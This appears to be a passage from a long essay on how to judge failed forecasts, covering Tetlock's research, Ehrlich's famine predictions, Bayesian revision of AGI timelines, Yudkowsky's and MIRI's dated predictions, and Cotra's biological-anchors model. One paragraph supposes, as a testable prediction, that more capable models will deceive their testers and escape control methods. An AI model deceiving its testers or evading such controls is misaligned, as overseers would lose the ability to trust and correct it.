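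5. Politics is too unpredictable for anyone to forecast, so her miss means nothing.
6. She made the right mistake, because it was safer to exaggerate the danger of a break-up than to ignore it.
7. She had allowed a 20 percent chance that Quebec would stay, and the unlikely thing happened.

Any of these can be true. The seventh *should* be true of one in five forecasts made at 80 percent. Tetlock's experts gave themselves away by using the defences selectively. Many said their own failed prediction was a near miss, but almost none excused a rival on the same grounds. Some hedgehogs argued that long-run trends would prove them right, but hedgehogs held opposing ideologies, so most of them had to be wrong about the long run too. Tetlock also adjusted the scores to allow for near misses and "right mistakes", and the hedgehogs still scored worse.

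In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues later extended this kind of check to longer forecasts. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about the following 5, 10 and 25 years. To test the near-miss defence, they rescored the border forecasts as if the failed secessions of Quebec, Scotland and Kurdistan had succeeded, and specialists still did no better than other educated forecasters.

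The same paper bears on the fifth defence. Specialists in nuclear proliferation forecast better than non-specialists which countries would get the bomb, even 25 years ahead. When they thought a country more likely than not to declare itself a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for non-specialists. The researchers admit that they chose easy questions from a calm period. Still, an expert who made a confident long-range forecast can't later claim that all such forecasting is hopeless without explaining why she made one.

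### Ehrlich's famines and his bet with Simon

The biologist Paul Ehrlich, whom critics often compare to Yudkowsky, used several of these defences. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), he wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve during the 1970s whatever emergency programmes governments began. He therefore called for population control in the United States, preferably through changed values but "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail."

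Famines occurred in the 1970s, including a terrible one in Bangladesh, but none were on the predicted scale, and the world's death rate fell. New varieties of wheat and rice had greatly increased harvests in Asia.

Julian Simon, an economist who thought human ingenuity would keep resources plentiful, challenged Ehrlich to a bet in 1980. Ehrlich and two colleagues picked copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, and bought $200 worth of each on paper. If the basket cost more in 1990 after allowing for inflation, Simon would pay the difference, and if it cost less, they would. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, but the real price of all five metals fell, and Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07.

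Ehrlich later said that metal prices were a poor measure of what worried him, and the objection has some merit. The economists Katherine Kiel, Victor Matheson and Kevin Golembiewski found that Ehrlich's side would have won the same bet in most other ten-year periods since 1900. So Simon was partly lucky in his decade, and the result is weak evidence about scarcity in general. But Ehrlich had chosen the metals himself. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon another bet, on fifteen trends including global temperature. Simon refused because the trends didn't measure human welfare, and each man wanted to bet on the quantities his own theory handled best.

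Paul and Anne Ehrlich published a defence of their famine predictions in 2009. They conceded that the book's scenarios had been far off, particularly in their timing, and that they had underestimated the world's resilience. They also said that the book had been too optimistic about the future. Klein (2009), in *Department of They Just Don’t Get It*, called Ehrlich unrepentant, which is a fair description of his general outlook but leaves out the concession.

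The Ehrlichs can reasonably be defended. Population was growing at about 2 percent a year when they wrote, close to the fastest rate ever. Norman Borlaug, who won a Nobel Peace Prize for breeding the new wheat, warned in 1970 that it had given only temporary relief. If the harvests had failed to keep up, a warning in 1968 would have looked wise. But Ehrlich had said that no emergency programme could prevent the famines. That ruled out a rescue by better farming, so he couldn't afterwards treat it as an outside shock that spoiled a sound forecast.

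The Ehrlichs also said that they had written scenarios, meaning stories to help readers think about the future. Tetlock had some evidence that scenarios mislead even the people who work through them, by making each vivid path, to disaster or otherwise, seem more likely than it should. When he divided the question of Canada's break-up into detailed sub-scenarios, the probabilities that experts gave to all the branches added up to 1.58 on average, when they should total no more than 1. The foxes did worst, with a total of 2.09.

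The bet was a better test than the book because the two sides fixed the date, the metals and the payment in advance. But neither man said how far losing would change his mind. Tetlock and colleagues propose that rival schools agree beforehand on how much confidence each would lose under each result, with a public scorecard to record whether each side kept its word.

### What a passing date does to a forecast

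Suppose that at the start of 2026 a forecaster is considering two views about AGI. She gives 60 percent to a fast view, on which AGI is equally likely to arrive at any moment from 2026 through 2030. She gives 40 percent to a slow view, on which it is equally likely to arrive at any moment from 2026 through 2045. Each year through 2030 therefore has a 14 percent chance of AGI arriving (0.6 × 1/5 + 0.4 × 1/20). The total reaches 50 percent after about 3.6 years, so her median is July 2029.

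Two years pass without AGI. On the fast view there was a 60 percent chance of this, because three of the five years are still to come. On the slow view there was a 90 percent chance, because eighteen of the twenty are. Bayes' theorem gives her new confidence in the fast view:

0.6 × 0.6 / (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 50 percent

Half her probability now lies in the next three years and the other half in the next eighteen. Each of the next three years has a chance of about 19 percent (0.5 × 1/3 + 0.5 × 1/18), and she reaches 50 percent in July 2030. She has pushed her forecast back by a year and made no mistake. If AGI still doesn't come, the later revisions are larger:

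| At the start of | Confidence in the fast view | Median arrival | Years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 60% | July 2029 | 3.6 |
| 2028 | 50% | July 2030 | 2.6 |
| 2030 | 27% | January 2035 | 5.0 |
| 2031 | 0% | July 2038 | 7.5 |

Every number in the table follows from what she believed in 2026, and she could have published the whole table then. Someone who saw only the third column would probably still accuse her of pushing the date back to avoid being wrong. Between 2028 and 2030 her median moves back by more than two years, because she is shifting from the fast view to the slow one.

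At the end of 2030 the fast view has been ruled out, because AGI did not arrive in the period it allowed. She would be making an excuse if she now claimed that the fast view had always meant 2031 to 2035 and kept her 60 percent on it. This is the fourth of Tetlock's defences. Her median would then be May 2034, about four years earlier than correct updating gives, so a smaller delay in the forecast can be more suspicious than a larger one.

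### Signs of bias

Anybody who knew her assumptions could have predicted in 2026 that her median would slip if nothing happened. This doesn't make her biased, because something might have happened. She gave AGI a 28 percent chance of arriving in the first two years. If it had, her confidence in the fast view should have risen to about 86 percent. The two possible changes cancel out:

0.28 × 86% + 0.72 × 50% = 60%

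That is where she started, and it has to be. If a forecaster expects, averaging over everything that could happen, to be less confident next year, she already has a reason to be less confident today. Revisions that others can predict in advance are a sign of bias only when the average includes the outcome in which the event arrives. (The rule is exact for probabilities and for the average expected date. Medians can depart from it a little.)

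Critics who list a forecaster's postponements usually look only at cases in which nothing arrived. For AGI they have little choice, because there will be no other cases until it exists. It's better to look at many forecasts of smaller things, such as when a model will reach a certain test score, and see whether the same people keep revising in one direction. News about AI should also move an honest forecaster's dates earlier in some years and later in others.

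Another suspicious pattern is a median that stays the same distance away. A forecaster might say in 2016 that AGI is ten years off and say the same in 2026. This can be consistent. If the chance of arrival is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance over T years is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

where f is the chance in one year. Tetlock and colleagues use this formula to show that a 1 percent yearly risk of nuclear war amounts to 63.4 percent over a century. With f at 6.7 percent, the chance over ten years is 50 percent. Since an uneventful year leaves f unchanged, the median stays ten years ahead forever.

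But hardly any AI forecasters think about it this way. They argue that money, chips and research are bringing AGI closer, so the yearly chance should rise and the distance should shrink. If it doesn't, they need to say what went more slowly than they expected. Even someone who does believe in a constant chance should eventually start to doubt the figure, because three uneventful decades in a row would have had a probability of one in eight.

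The clearest sign of bias is a definition that changes after the event. A forecaster who promised AGI by 2027 could declare at the end of that year that the chatbots on sale already qualify. A sceptic could also demand more once a machine meets the original definition. To prevent this, forecasters try to write questions that pass what Tetlock and colleagues call the clairvoyance test, meaning that someone who could see the future should be able to answer without asking what the question means. For their own forecasts about nuclear weapons, Tetlock and colleagues asked whether a country would officially declare that it had them and conduct at least one verifiable test explosion. People could still argue about India, which had the capability long before its tests in 1998. The researchers rescored the forecasts with India as an earlier nuclear power, and the five-year scores didn't change.

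### Whether a late arrival makes AI less dangerous

A late arrival leaves a conditional risk claim untouched if the danger has nothing to do with the date, because harmless AGI and deadly AGI were then equally likely to be late. Often, though, the two are related. Imagine someone who is evenly divided between two theories. On the first, a few insights will produce a sudden leap in machine intelligence. She thinks this theory implies a 70 percent chance of AGI within ten years and a 90 percent chance of disaster whenever it comes. On the second, progress is gradual, with a 30 percent chance of AGI within ten years and a 20 percent chance of disaster. Her overall estimate of the danger is 55 percent. Ten years pass without AGI. Her confidence in the first theory falls from 50 to 30 percent, and her estimate of the danger falls with it:

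0.3 × 90% + 0.7 × 20% = 41%

A missed date is evidence against the predicted danger if the forecaster got both from the same theory. She may also have a separate reason to be less worried if researchers used the extra years to make AI safer.

A forecast that gives a modest probability of catastrophe by a certain date loses little credibility when the date passes and nothing has happened. In 1997 Tetlock asked a few dozen people how likely a nuclear war was over the next 25 years. The proliferation specialists averaged 11 percent and the others 18 percent. No war came, so the specialists scored better. But a reader who had considered the two figures equally likely to be right should afterwards have given the specialists' figure only a 52 percent chance (0.89 / (0.89 + 0.82)). Tetlock and colleagues point out that a war would have hurt the specialists' scores more than the others'. For catastrophes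 they recommend a scoring rule that heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

All this can look like an elaborate way of never being wrong, as Andreessen and other critics complain. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought that scientists protect the hard core of a research programme with a belt of secondary assumptions, which they can give up one at a time. Here the hard core is the claim that superhuman AI would probably be disastrous, and the timelines are part of the belt. Tetlock and colleagues say that both sides in their own dispute about long-range forecasting have enough such assumptions to survive almost any result, and they single out the habit of asking "must I believe this?" about unwelcome facts.

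The complaint is right about the risk of self-deception, but it doesn't show that the claim is empty. An engineer can predict that a bridge will collapse under a hundred trucks by relying on a theory of how steel behaves, which other people can test with smaller loads. Someone who makes a claim about superhuman AI likewise has to make falsifiable predictions about weaker systems. She might predict that models will deceive their testers more often as they become more capable, or that methods for controlling one generation of models will fail on the next.

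A forecaster's predictions must be able to lower her confidence in her theory if they fail. Suppose she is 70 percent confident in her theory of the danger. She thinks researchers have an 80 percent chance of catching models in serious deception by a certain date if the theory is true, and a 40 percent chance if it's false. If they catch some, her confidence should rise to 82 percent. If they don't, it should fall to 44 percent. She may object that a very capable model would hide its deception, so finding none proves little. In that case she must lower the 80 percent, and then catching a model will also support her theory less. She can't count discovered deception as strong confirmation and its absence as no evidence at all.

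Critics have the same kind of obligation. They can accept every result about weaker systems and still deny that it applies to superhuman ones, but then they should say which results would worry them.

### A checklist

Four questions help to separate a revision from an excuse:

- **Did the forecaster record the forecast beforehand?** A useful record gives a probability, a date and a definition. Memory won't do, because many of Tetlock's experts later recalled giving higher probabilities to what happened than they really had.
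- **Did the forecaster admit the miss?** The admission should use the original terms. Someone who gave an event 90 percent by a certain year has more to explain than someone who gave it 50.
- **Did the evidence justify the size of the change?** Most of Tetlock's experts changed too little. It is also possible to change too much, for example by abandoning a whole theory because something it made 80 percent likely didn't occur.
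- **Did anything that depended on the forecast change?** Ehrlich's case for compulsion relied on famine being close, so a later date should have weakened it. The same goes for a campaigner who wants emergency laws because AGI is two years away. Conduct can also reveal a revision that nobody announces. Jensen's followers went on repeating his excuses, but they built no shelters for the comet.

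## Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute: dates given, withdrawn and avoided

Pessimists Archive predicted that if doomsday failed to arrive, Eliezer Yudkowsky would concede only that his timing was wrong, as Ehrlich did with his predicted famines. Yudkowsky has been writing about the end of the human era since 1996. Readers can already check part of that prediction, because he gave dates as a young man that have now passed.

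### Nanotechnology by 2010, a transhuman AI by 2020

Yudkowsky was a teenager when he first wrote about the Singularity, the point at which minds smarter than ours take over technological progress. A later version of his essay, *Staring into the Singularity 1.2.5* (2001), opens by asking what happens if computing speeds double every two years and then computer-based AIs start doing the research. After one doubling the AIs think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes them one year, the one after that six months, and so on:

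2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

In the calculation, computing speed becomes infinite four years after the AIs start work. But researchers also have to wait for factories and experiments, and faster thinking doesn't shorten those waits in proportion. The calculation also doesn't give a calendar date, because the four years begin only when such AIs exist.

Yudkowsky gave other dates elsewhere, several of which Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, collected in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022). In an essay last revised in 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky discussed machines that could build things atom by atom. He recalled a trend line that reached the atomic scale around 2035, and cited a figure of 2013 from Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularized nanotechnology. "My own guess would be no later than 2010," he wrote. He thought the technology was powerful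 enough to destroy the planet and was virtually certain that somebody would then misuse it. He saw no lasting escape except to build a superintelligence first.

As Garfinkel understands it, this fear was a large part of the reason for founding the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The institute originally meant to build AGI itself. In 2001 Yudkowsky expected its small team to produce an AI that would "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010." The institute sponsored Flare, a new programming language that, according to its documentation, would solve problems no other language could realistically handle. Yudkowsky also wrote a long design document for a mind that could become smarter than its makers. Garfinkel, who had only skimmed the design, knew of no promising later work that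 built on it.

Both forecasts failed. Nobody had world-destroying nanotechnology in 2010, and the institute had not built a transhuman AI by the end of 2020.

### What he took back in 2008

By then Yudkowsky had publicly disowned the plan in two blog posts now on LessWrong. The earlier one, *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* (2008), reconstructs the argument that persuaded him, at about eighteen, that building a superintelligence was the right thing to do, whatever its goals turned out to be.

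The argument was that life either has a meaning or doesn't. If it doesn't, every outcome is worth zero, so building a superintelligence is no worse than anything else and that possibility can be ignored. If it does, humans have failed for millennia to agree on what the meaning is, and a superintelligence could find out. So people should build one. By this reasoning, anyone who objected that it might wipe out humanity was saying either that wiping out humanity was right or that nothing was right, in which case there was no reason not to build it.

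Yudkowsky's main objection in 2008 was that he had assumed, without noticing, that any mind which worked out what it should do would be bound to do it, and that this "should" would be what people mean by "right". Without that assumption, a superintelligence can understand human morality perfectly well and ignore it. He also remembered that he had been in a hurry because he feared nanoweapons would arrive first, and that he had used the emergency as an excuse for not defining his terms.

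In the later post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), he dates the change to late 2002, when he looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw what they would have done if they had worked. "I hadn't been updating," he writes of the preceding six years. He decided that he had to stop and tell people he was not ready to write code, although anyone in his field who said that lost status at once. He also says he refused to console himself by announcing that he had almost destroyed the world, which would have flattered him, or by pointing out that he had never had any working code, which would have excused him.

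Yudkowsky changed his mind before any event had refuted him, which makes it hard to treat this as a sect coping with a failed prophecy. In late 2002 his likeliest dates, 2008 and 2010, were still years away, and most of the 2005–2020 window remained even when he published the posts. He had found a flaw in his own argument, and it made him give up the project he had built an institute around. Hiram Edson moved Christ's arrival to a room in heaven that nobody could see, whereas Yudkowsky concluded that the AI he had expected to save humanity would probably kill everyone.

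Yudkowsky still thought that superintelligence was coming, that its arrival would settle humanity's future, and that a few people with the right theory could build it. By 2005, Garfinkel notes, he was telling potential recruits that his newest theory of AI might let the institute manage with a very small team, provided its members were brilliant. The 2002 reversal had evidently made him careful about when to start, but had done much less to weaken his confidence that his group could succeed.

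Shane Legg, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind two years later, objected to this in the comments under the 2008 post. He thought that making a powerful AI safe would take longer than building the first one, so a group that insisted on solving safety first would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems were one. So far Legg seems closer to the truth, since the companies that now lead the field did not wait for a solution. Another reader, Cormac, asked how much these "gross past failures" had lowered Yudkowsky's confidence in his current thinking. Yudkowsky doesn't answer this in the post, and Garfinkel raised much the same question fourteen years later.

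Yudkowsky has been open about all of this. He has told readers to treat whatever he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name, and he collected the posts about his mistakes in *Yudkowsky's Coming of Age* (2017), which he offers as a case study of irrational belief. By the time Yudkowsky (2016) argued with the economist Bryan Caplan about AI risk, he had reversed his old view. His first premise was the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an intelligent system can pursue almost any goal, good or bad.

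### A loan until 2030

After these retractions, Yudkowsky became reluctant to name years. In December 2021, while attacking a forecast that estimated AGI's arrival from the computing power of brains, he wrote that he thought naming particular years harmed clear thinking. He feared that any probabilities he stated would be worse than his unspoken intuitions. His more recent dates appear only in his bets.

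Yudkowsky's best-known bet is with Caplan, who had never lost a public bet. Caplan paid him $100 in January 2017, in advance because Yudkowsky could not collect if the world ended (Caplan, 2017). Yudkowsky must pay Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. The terms are generous to Caplan, who wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface.

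It is tempting to read this as a prediction of doom by 2030, but the arithmetic doesn't support that. Suppose Yudkowsky could otherwise borrow at an interest rate of r above inflation for the 13 years, and let p be the chance that the world ends. He breaks even when

(1 − p) × 200 = 100 × (1 + r)^13

At a real interest rate of 2 percent, p is about 35 percent. At 5.5 percent it is zero, so someone whose bank charges more than that would gain by taking Caplan's money even if they had no fear of AI. Caplan called the wager mainly a bet on interest rates, and the economist Scott Sumner asked in the comments how it differed from a loan.

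Yudkowsky's explanation of the bet was mostly a joke. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016 while Caplan kept winning, so he proposed to exploit the pattern by having Caplan bet on humanity's survival. He wrote that the bet "does not necessarily represent a strong epistemic stance", but added that a world lasting until 2030 seemed the most he could reasonably ask of Caplan's luck. That remark is better evidence of short timelines than the $100 is, though it gives no probability. Caplan later wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that, for all Yudkowsky's disciples, nobody else had tried to make the same bet with him until Greg Colburn did.

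A reader of Caplan's blog described an older bet that may be more revealing. He said that he paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008, and that Yudkowsky will owe him $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if somebody builds an unaligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. The bet has no deadline and concerns only the conditional risk claim. Ignoring interest, it is worth taking for Yudkowsky if he thinks the chance of having to pay is below 1 percent. The stake is tiny, and the two might argue for years over what counts as superintelligent, but the bet is a partial answer to Andreessen's question about what would falsify the hypothesis.

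One of the bets Yudkowsky lost in 2016 was that DeepMind's program AlphaGo would not beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters, whom Tetlock's team had selected for their accuracy, also expected Lee to win. Yudkowsky had underestimated AI, which is an odd mistake for someone protecting a prophecy of imminent superintelligence.

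### The mathematics olympiad

In late 2021 Yudkowsky debated Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who expected AI to transform the world more gradually than Yudkowsky did. They spent hours looking for a forecast that would show which of them was right, with little success. Yudkowsky listed some events he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own, such as the world economy doubling in some four-year period before the world ends. Christiano was willing to bet on fast growth, but pointed out that Yudkowsky could hardly win such a bet before 2045 unless the world was about to end, when a payout would be hard to arrange.

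Yudkowsky and Christiano did find a disagreement about the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual contest in which the best school-age mathematicians get six hard problems. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano gave an 8 percent chance that an AI built before the contest would win a gold medal between 2022 and 2025, and a 4 percent chance that one would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky put the chance of a gold at 16 percent or more. Forecasters on the site Metaculus then put it at about 8 percent, and their median date for a gold was 2039.

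Christiano proposed keeping score in bits, with each bit doubling the weight an observer gives to one man relative to the other. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would gain log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If none did, Christiano would gain log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit, because both men had given failure similarly high probabilities.

In July 2025 OpenAI and Google both announced experimental models that had solved the first five of the six problems but not the last, which was the hardest. Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, reports that Google's model scored 35 points out of 42, the same as OpenAI's.

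The two men had left some terms unsettled. Christiano used the rules of a public challenge that required the AI to be open-source before the contest, a condition Yudkowsky had objected to when he made his estimate. In a comment on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano also acknowledged that they had never agreed whether the deadline was the 2025 contest or the end of that year. Neither point caused trouble. According to a reader of Christiano's post, the market resolved to yes and Christiano confirmed it.

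Yudkowsky won a bit of credit because his forecast was less wrong, but at 16 percent he too had expected the event not to happen. One commenter had guessed at the time that most people working in deep learning would give a higher probability than either man. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) also cautions that the contest revealed little about new capabilities, because the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved.

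Christiano had written down beforehand how losing would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 would rise from 25 percent to perhaps 40, and his probability of a sudden takeoff, in which AI goes from modest to overwhelming very quickly, would rise from 30 percent to 50. He also warned that neither of them had thought carefully about the question, and that it would be reasonable not to change one's views much. Very few people in this dispute have stated their planned revisions so exactly, and Yudkowsky did not publish a matching list of the changes he would make if he lost.

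### Garfinkel's case against deferring to him

In April 2022 Yudkowsky published the post usually known as "Death with Dignity", which he framed as an announcement of MIRI's new strategy. He argued that humanity was almost certain to fail at making superintelligence safe, and that people should measure their work by how much it improved the odds of survival. A project that doubled a minute chance of survival would earn one bit of dignity. Although he published the post on April Fools' Day, nothing he has written since suggests that he was joking about the odds.

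The post frightened people, and Garfinkel wrote his critique mostly in response. He took AI risk seriously himself, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe this century in the low to mid single digits of percent. He argued that people should give Yudkowsky's figure no more weight than that of any other clever person who had long studied the subject.

The missed dates for nanotechnology and the institute's AI were his clearest evidence. The rest depended more on judgement. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky had pictured "a brain in a box in a basement", meaning a small team that finds a few deep insights and writes an AI, which then improves its own code and takes over. He thought computing power would matter little. AI has since advanced through enormous quantities of computing power and data, and Hanson had argued in that debate that Yudkowsky was underrating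 both. (Hanson was no prophet either. He had praised Cyc, a project to type common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end.)

Garfinkel also wrote that Yudkowsky had thought it at least plausible that economic output could rise by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week. This is the weakest of his examples, because in the passage Garfinkel quotes in a footnote, Yudkowsky says that the figure "doesn't sound right" except for the very end of the process, and allows for some years of work before the AI reaches a critical point.

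A stronger point is that Yudkowsky became more confident of doom even as other researchers challenged arguments for it. He recalls putting the chance at around 50 percent in the early 2010s, when the usual argument started from a very sudden takeoff, a premise many researchers later came to doubt. Another argument, which he put at the front of a 2016 introduction to the subject, used theorems about rational choice to infer how advanced AIs would behave. Critics such as the alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that the theorems imply little about real systems. Yet by 2022 Yudkowsky's estimate had risen to nearly 100 percent. He may have had good new reasons, such as AI advancing quickly while alignment research did not. But someone who grows more confident in a belief after losing some of the support for it ought to explain what more than made up for the loss.

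Yudkowsky was about twenty when he wrote those pieces and has since disowned them, and Garfinkel concedes that bringing up the nanotechnology forecast may be unfair. He defends doing so because the forecast closely resembles Yudkowsky's later view, in that he was unusually confident that a new technology would soon kill everyone, and because Garfinkel could not tell when Yudkowsky had dropped it. Garfinkel also found that Yudkowsky's retractions explain why he was slow to see the danger of AI, but include little about why he had been so sure of his forecasts. That seems right about the two posts from 2008, in which Yudkowsky treats his old plan as reckless and hardly mentions that he had also been far too optimistic about building anything.

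The alignment researcher Richard Ngo objected to the whole method. "A mixed track record is the price of entry," he wrote under the post, since people with spotless records have mostly never made a big claim. He thought Yudkowsky's successes mattered more. Yudkowsky had worked out much of the case for AI risk when almost nobody else was thinking about it, and a large community had since moved towards his view. Garfinkel had left such successes out on purpose. He labelled his examples cherry-picked and said a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He later granted that he should have either dropped his overall claim about deference or defended it more explicitly.

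The community's agreement is weaker evidence than Ngo suggests, because Yudkowsky did much to build that community. Ngo also shared Garfinkel's main complaint, that Yudkowsky was systematically overconfident, and proposed that readers correct for this and then take the corrected worldview seriously. Shah replied with an example of how much this correction could matter. If AI is 99.99 percent certain to kill everyone, work to prevent an extinction-level pandemic makes a difference in only one future out of 10,000, but if the chance is below 50 percent, the same work makes a difference in more than half. The 99.99 percent was Shah's guess at Yudkowsky's view, but any figure close to 100 has a similar effect.

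Ngo's defence gives people good reason to read Yudkowsky. Garfinkel, however, was asking whether to believe Yudkowsky's percentage, and on that question he and Ngo disagreed less than the tone of their exchange suggests.

### From research to advocacy

MIRI spent most of the 2010s on mathematical research into alignment. At the end of 2020 it told supporters that its main line of research since 2017 had largely failed. In a January 2024 strategy update, it put policy and public communication ahead of research. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers that calls for an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

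This resembles the sequence in *When Prophecy Fails* only in outline. A campaign for converts followed a failure in both cases, but the institute's failure was in its research programme. Festinger argued that his believers needed converts because events had contradicted their belief, whereas failing to find a way to make superintelligence safe gives the institute, if anything, more reason to think it dangerous.

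After its founder's early dates passed, the institute also did the opposite of what the 1956 hypothesis predicts. It had been running a popular conference, the Singularity Summit, but soon after 2010 it gave the conference up, took its present name and moved from outreach towards research. This is only mild evidence against the hypothesis, because Yudkowsky had abandoned the plan behind the 2008–2010 date long before, and there may have been very few disappointed believers left to study.

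MIRI gave two reasons for its later turn to advocacy. It had come to think that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it thought that the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 had made the public and governments much more willing to discuss extinction. The second reason fits the dates, since the campaign came after the release. But organizations usually explain a change of direction as a response to an opportunity. A research institute whose research has failed also has to justify its staff, its donors' support and its years of effort, and advocacy gives it a way to do that. Dissonance could have contributed to the change along with the stated reasons, and the public record isn't enough to separate their effects.

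Yudkowsky's current proposal also draws on ideas he held before the failure. He doesn't expect anyone to solve alignment within a few years, and he hopes a halt would leave time to enhance human intelligence. In December 2002 he was already recommending research on enhancement and offering his ideas to anyone who could find a hundred million dollars a year to start it.

### Scoring the record

| Claim | Stated beforehand | What he said later | What he changed |
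|---|---|---|---|
| Nanotechnology by 2010 | A year, no probability | Disowned his early writing in general; Garfinkel knew of no specific admission | Came to fear AI more, at an unclear date |
| The institute's AI, 2005–2020 | A range and a likeliest date, no probability | Called the plan folly, without discussing the dates | Stopped preparing to build it in 2002 |
| A superintelligence would be moral | No date | Retracted it at length in 2008 | Made safety the condition for building anything |
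| AlphaGo would lose in 2016 | A cash bet | Admitted the loss within a year | Unclear |
| AI gold at the IMO by 2025 | At least 16 percent, loose terms | Won the comparison with Christiano | No update needed on his side of the bet |

Yudkowsky does better on the third row than any of the religious leaders whose dates passed, and better than most of Tetlock's experts. He stated the old belief in its original form, explained what was wrong with it and gave up the work that depended on it. Pessimists Archive's comparison with Ehrlich doesn't fit that row at all. It fits the nanotechnology forecast a little better, though Yudkowsky let that forecast lapse and doesn't seem to have claimed that only the timing was off.

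His later silence about years is harder to judge. He had twice been badly wrong about dates, so he arguably learned the right lesson when he stopped giving them. But over the same period he became nearly certain of the conditional claim, so his confidence moved from predictions that can be checked on a given date to one that can't. The title of the 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has no date and no "probably". If the early misses had taught him that he tends to be overconfident, he should have become less sure of the conditional claim too, and there is little sign that he did.

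Yudkowsky's prediction could be tested before everybody agrees that a superintelligence exists. In a small play-money market, *If most of the economy becomes automated without us all dying*, traders bet on whether he would admit error if AI systems came to earn a larger share of the world's income than human workers and people were still alive two years later. They put the probability at 46 percent, though there were so few traders that the figure means little. Yudkowsky could reasonably answer that an AI able to do most jobs need not be the superhuman kind he wrote about. He could settle that by saying in advance which systems would count.

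## Forecasts that proved too slow: biological anchors and expert surveys

Forecasters in the AI-risk community have also predicted dates that were too late. The best-known case is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report, in which she estimated that world-changing AI would arrive around 2050. Cotra worked at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization that has funded much of the research on AI safety. One would not expect this mistake from her if people who worry about AI always leaned towards predicting an early catastrophe.

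Open Philanthropy had already tried to learn from earlier misses. In 2016 Luke Muehlhauser, one of its researchers, reviewed what experts had predicted about AI since the 1950s. He found that the boldest forecasts of human-level AI dated from before about 1973, though later writers had exaggerated how bold they were. After those forecasts failed, few experts would discuss human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. After his own early misses, Yudkowsky also stopped naming years. Declining to make forecasts avoids another embarrassment, but it also prevents anyone from measuring the forecaster's accuracy.

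### How Cotra's model worked

Cotra forecast "transformative AI", meaning software that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. In the AXRP interview *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she specified that the software would make economic growth ten times faster, so that the world economy doubled every two and a half years instead of every 25. This is a higher bar than most definitions of AGI set.

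Her model estimates when somebody will be able to afford to train such a system. The first step is to guess how many arithmetic operations the training would take with the methods of 2020. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of that year, had taken roughly 10^23. Nobody knew the figure for transformative AI, so Cotra used six comparisons with biology, her "anchors":

| Anchor | Basis for the guess | Operations needed in 2020 (median) |
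|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | What a human brain computes while growing up, scaled up | 10^28 |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 10^31 |
| Genome | A network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3 × 10^33 |
| Medium horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting hours or days | 3 × 10^34 |
| Long horizon | The same, with tasks lasting up to years | 10^38 |
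| Evolution | What all animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10^41 |

She weighted each anchor and combined them into a single probability distribution. She then projected three trends: better algorithms reduce the number of operations needed, better chips make each operation cheaper, and companies spend more on their largest training runs. For any year, the model gives the probability that the largest affordable run would be large enough.

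The medium-horizon anchor shows how the trends combine. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020 and would buy twice as many every two and a half years. For this anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the requirement every two years until it had fallen a thousandfold. The cost of the training run is then

(3 × 10^34 ÷ gain from algorithms) ÷ (10^17 × gain from chips)

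In 2030 the gains are 32 and 16, and the run costs about $590 trillion, several times world output. The cost falls to $1.2 trillion in 2040 and to $73 billion by 2050, which a rich company or a government might pay.

Scott Alexander, a blogger widely read in the community, reported the combined result in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*: a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100. Cotra also published alternatives. *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* reports a median of 2040 under her most aggressive assumptions and 2090 under her most conservative ones.

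### Ten years earlier, two years later

In Cotra (2022), *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, she moved her own median from about 2050 to about 2040. Stein-Perlman (2022), in *Ajeya's TAI timeline shortened from 2050 to 2040*, was passing the news on by 3 August, almost four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Her probability for 2036 rose from 15 to 35 percent, and she worked out how strong her new evidence must have been to justify that:

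(0.35 / 0.65) ÷ (0.15 / 0.85) ≈ 3

So everything she had seen and thought since 2020 had to be about three times as likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 as if it doesn't.

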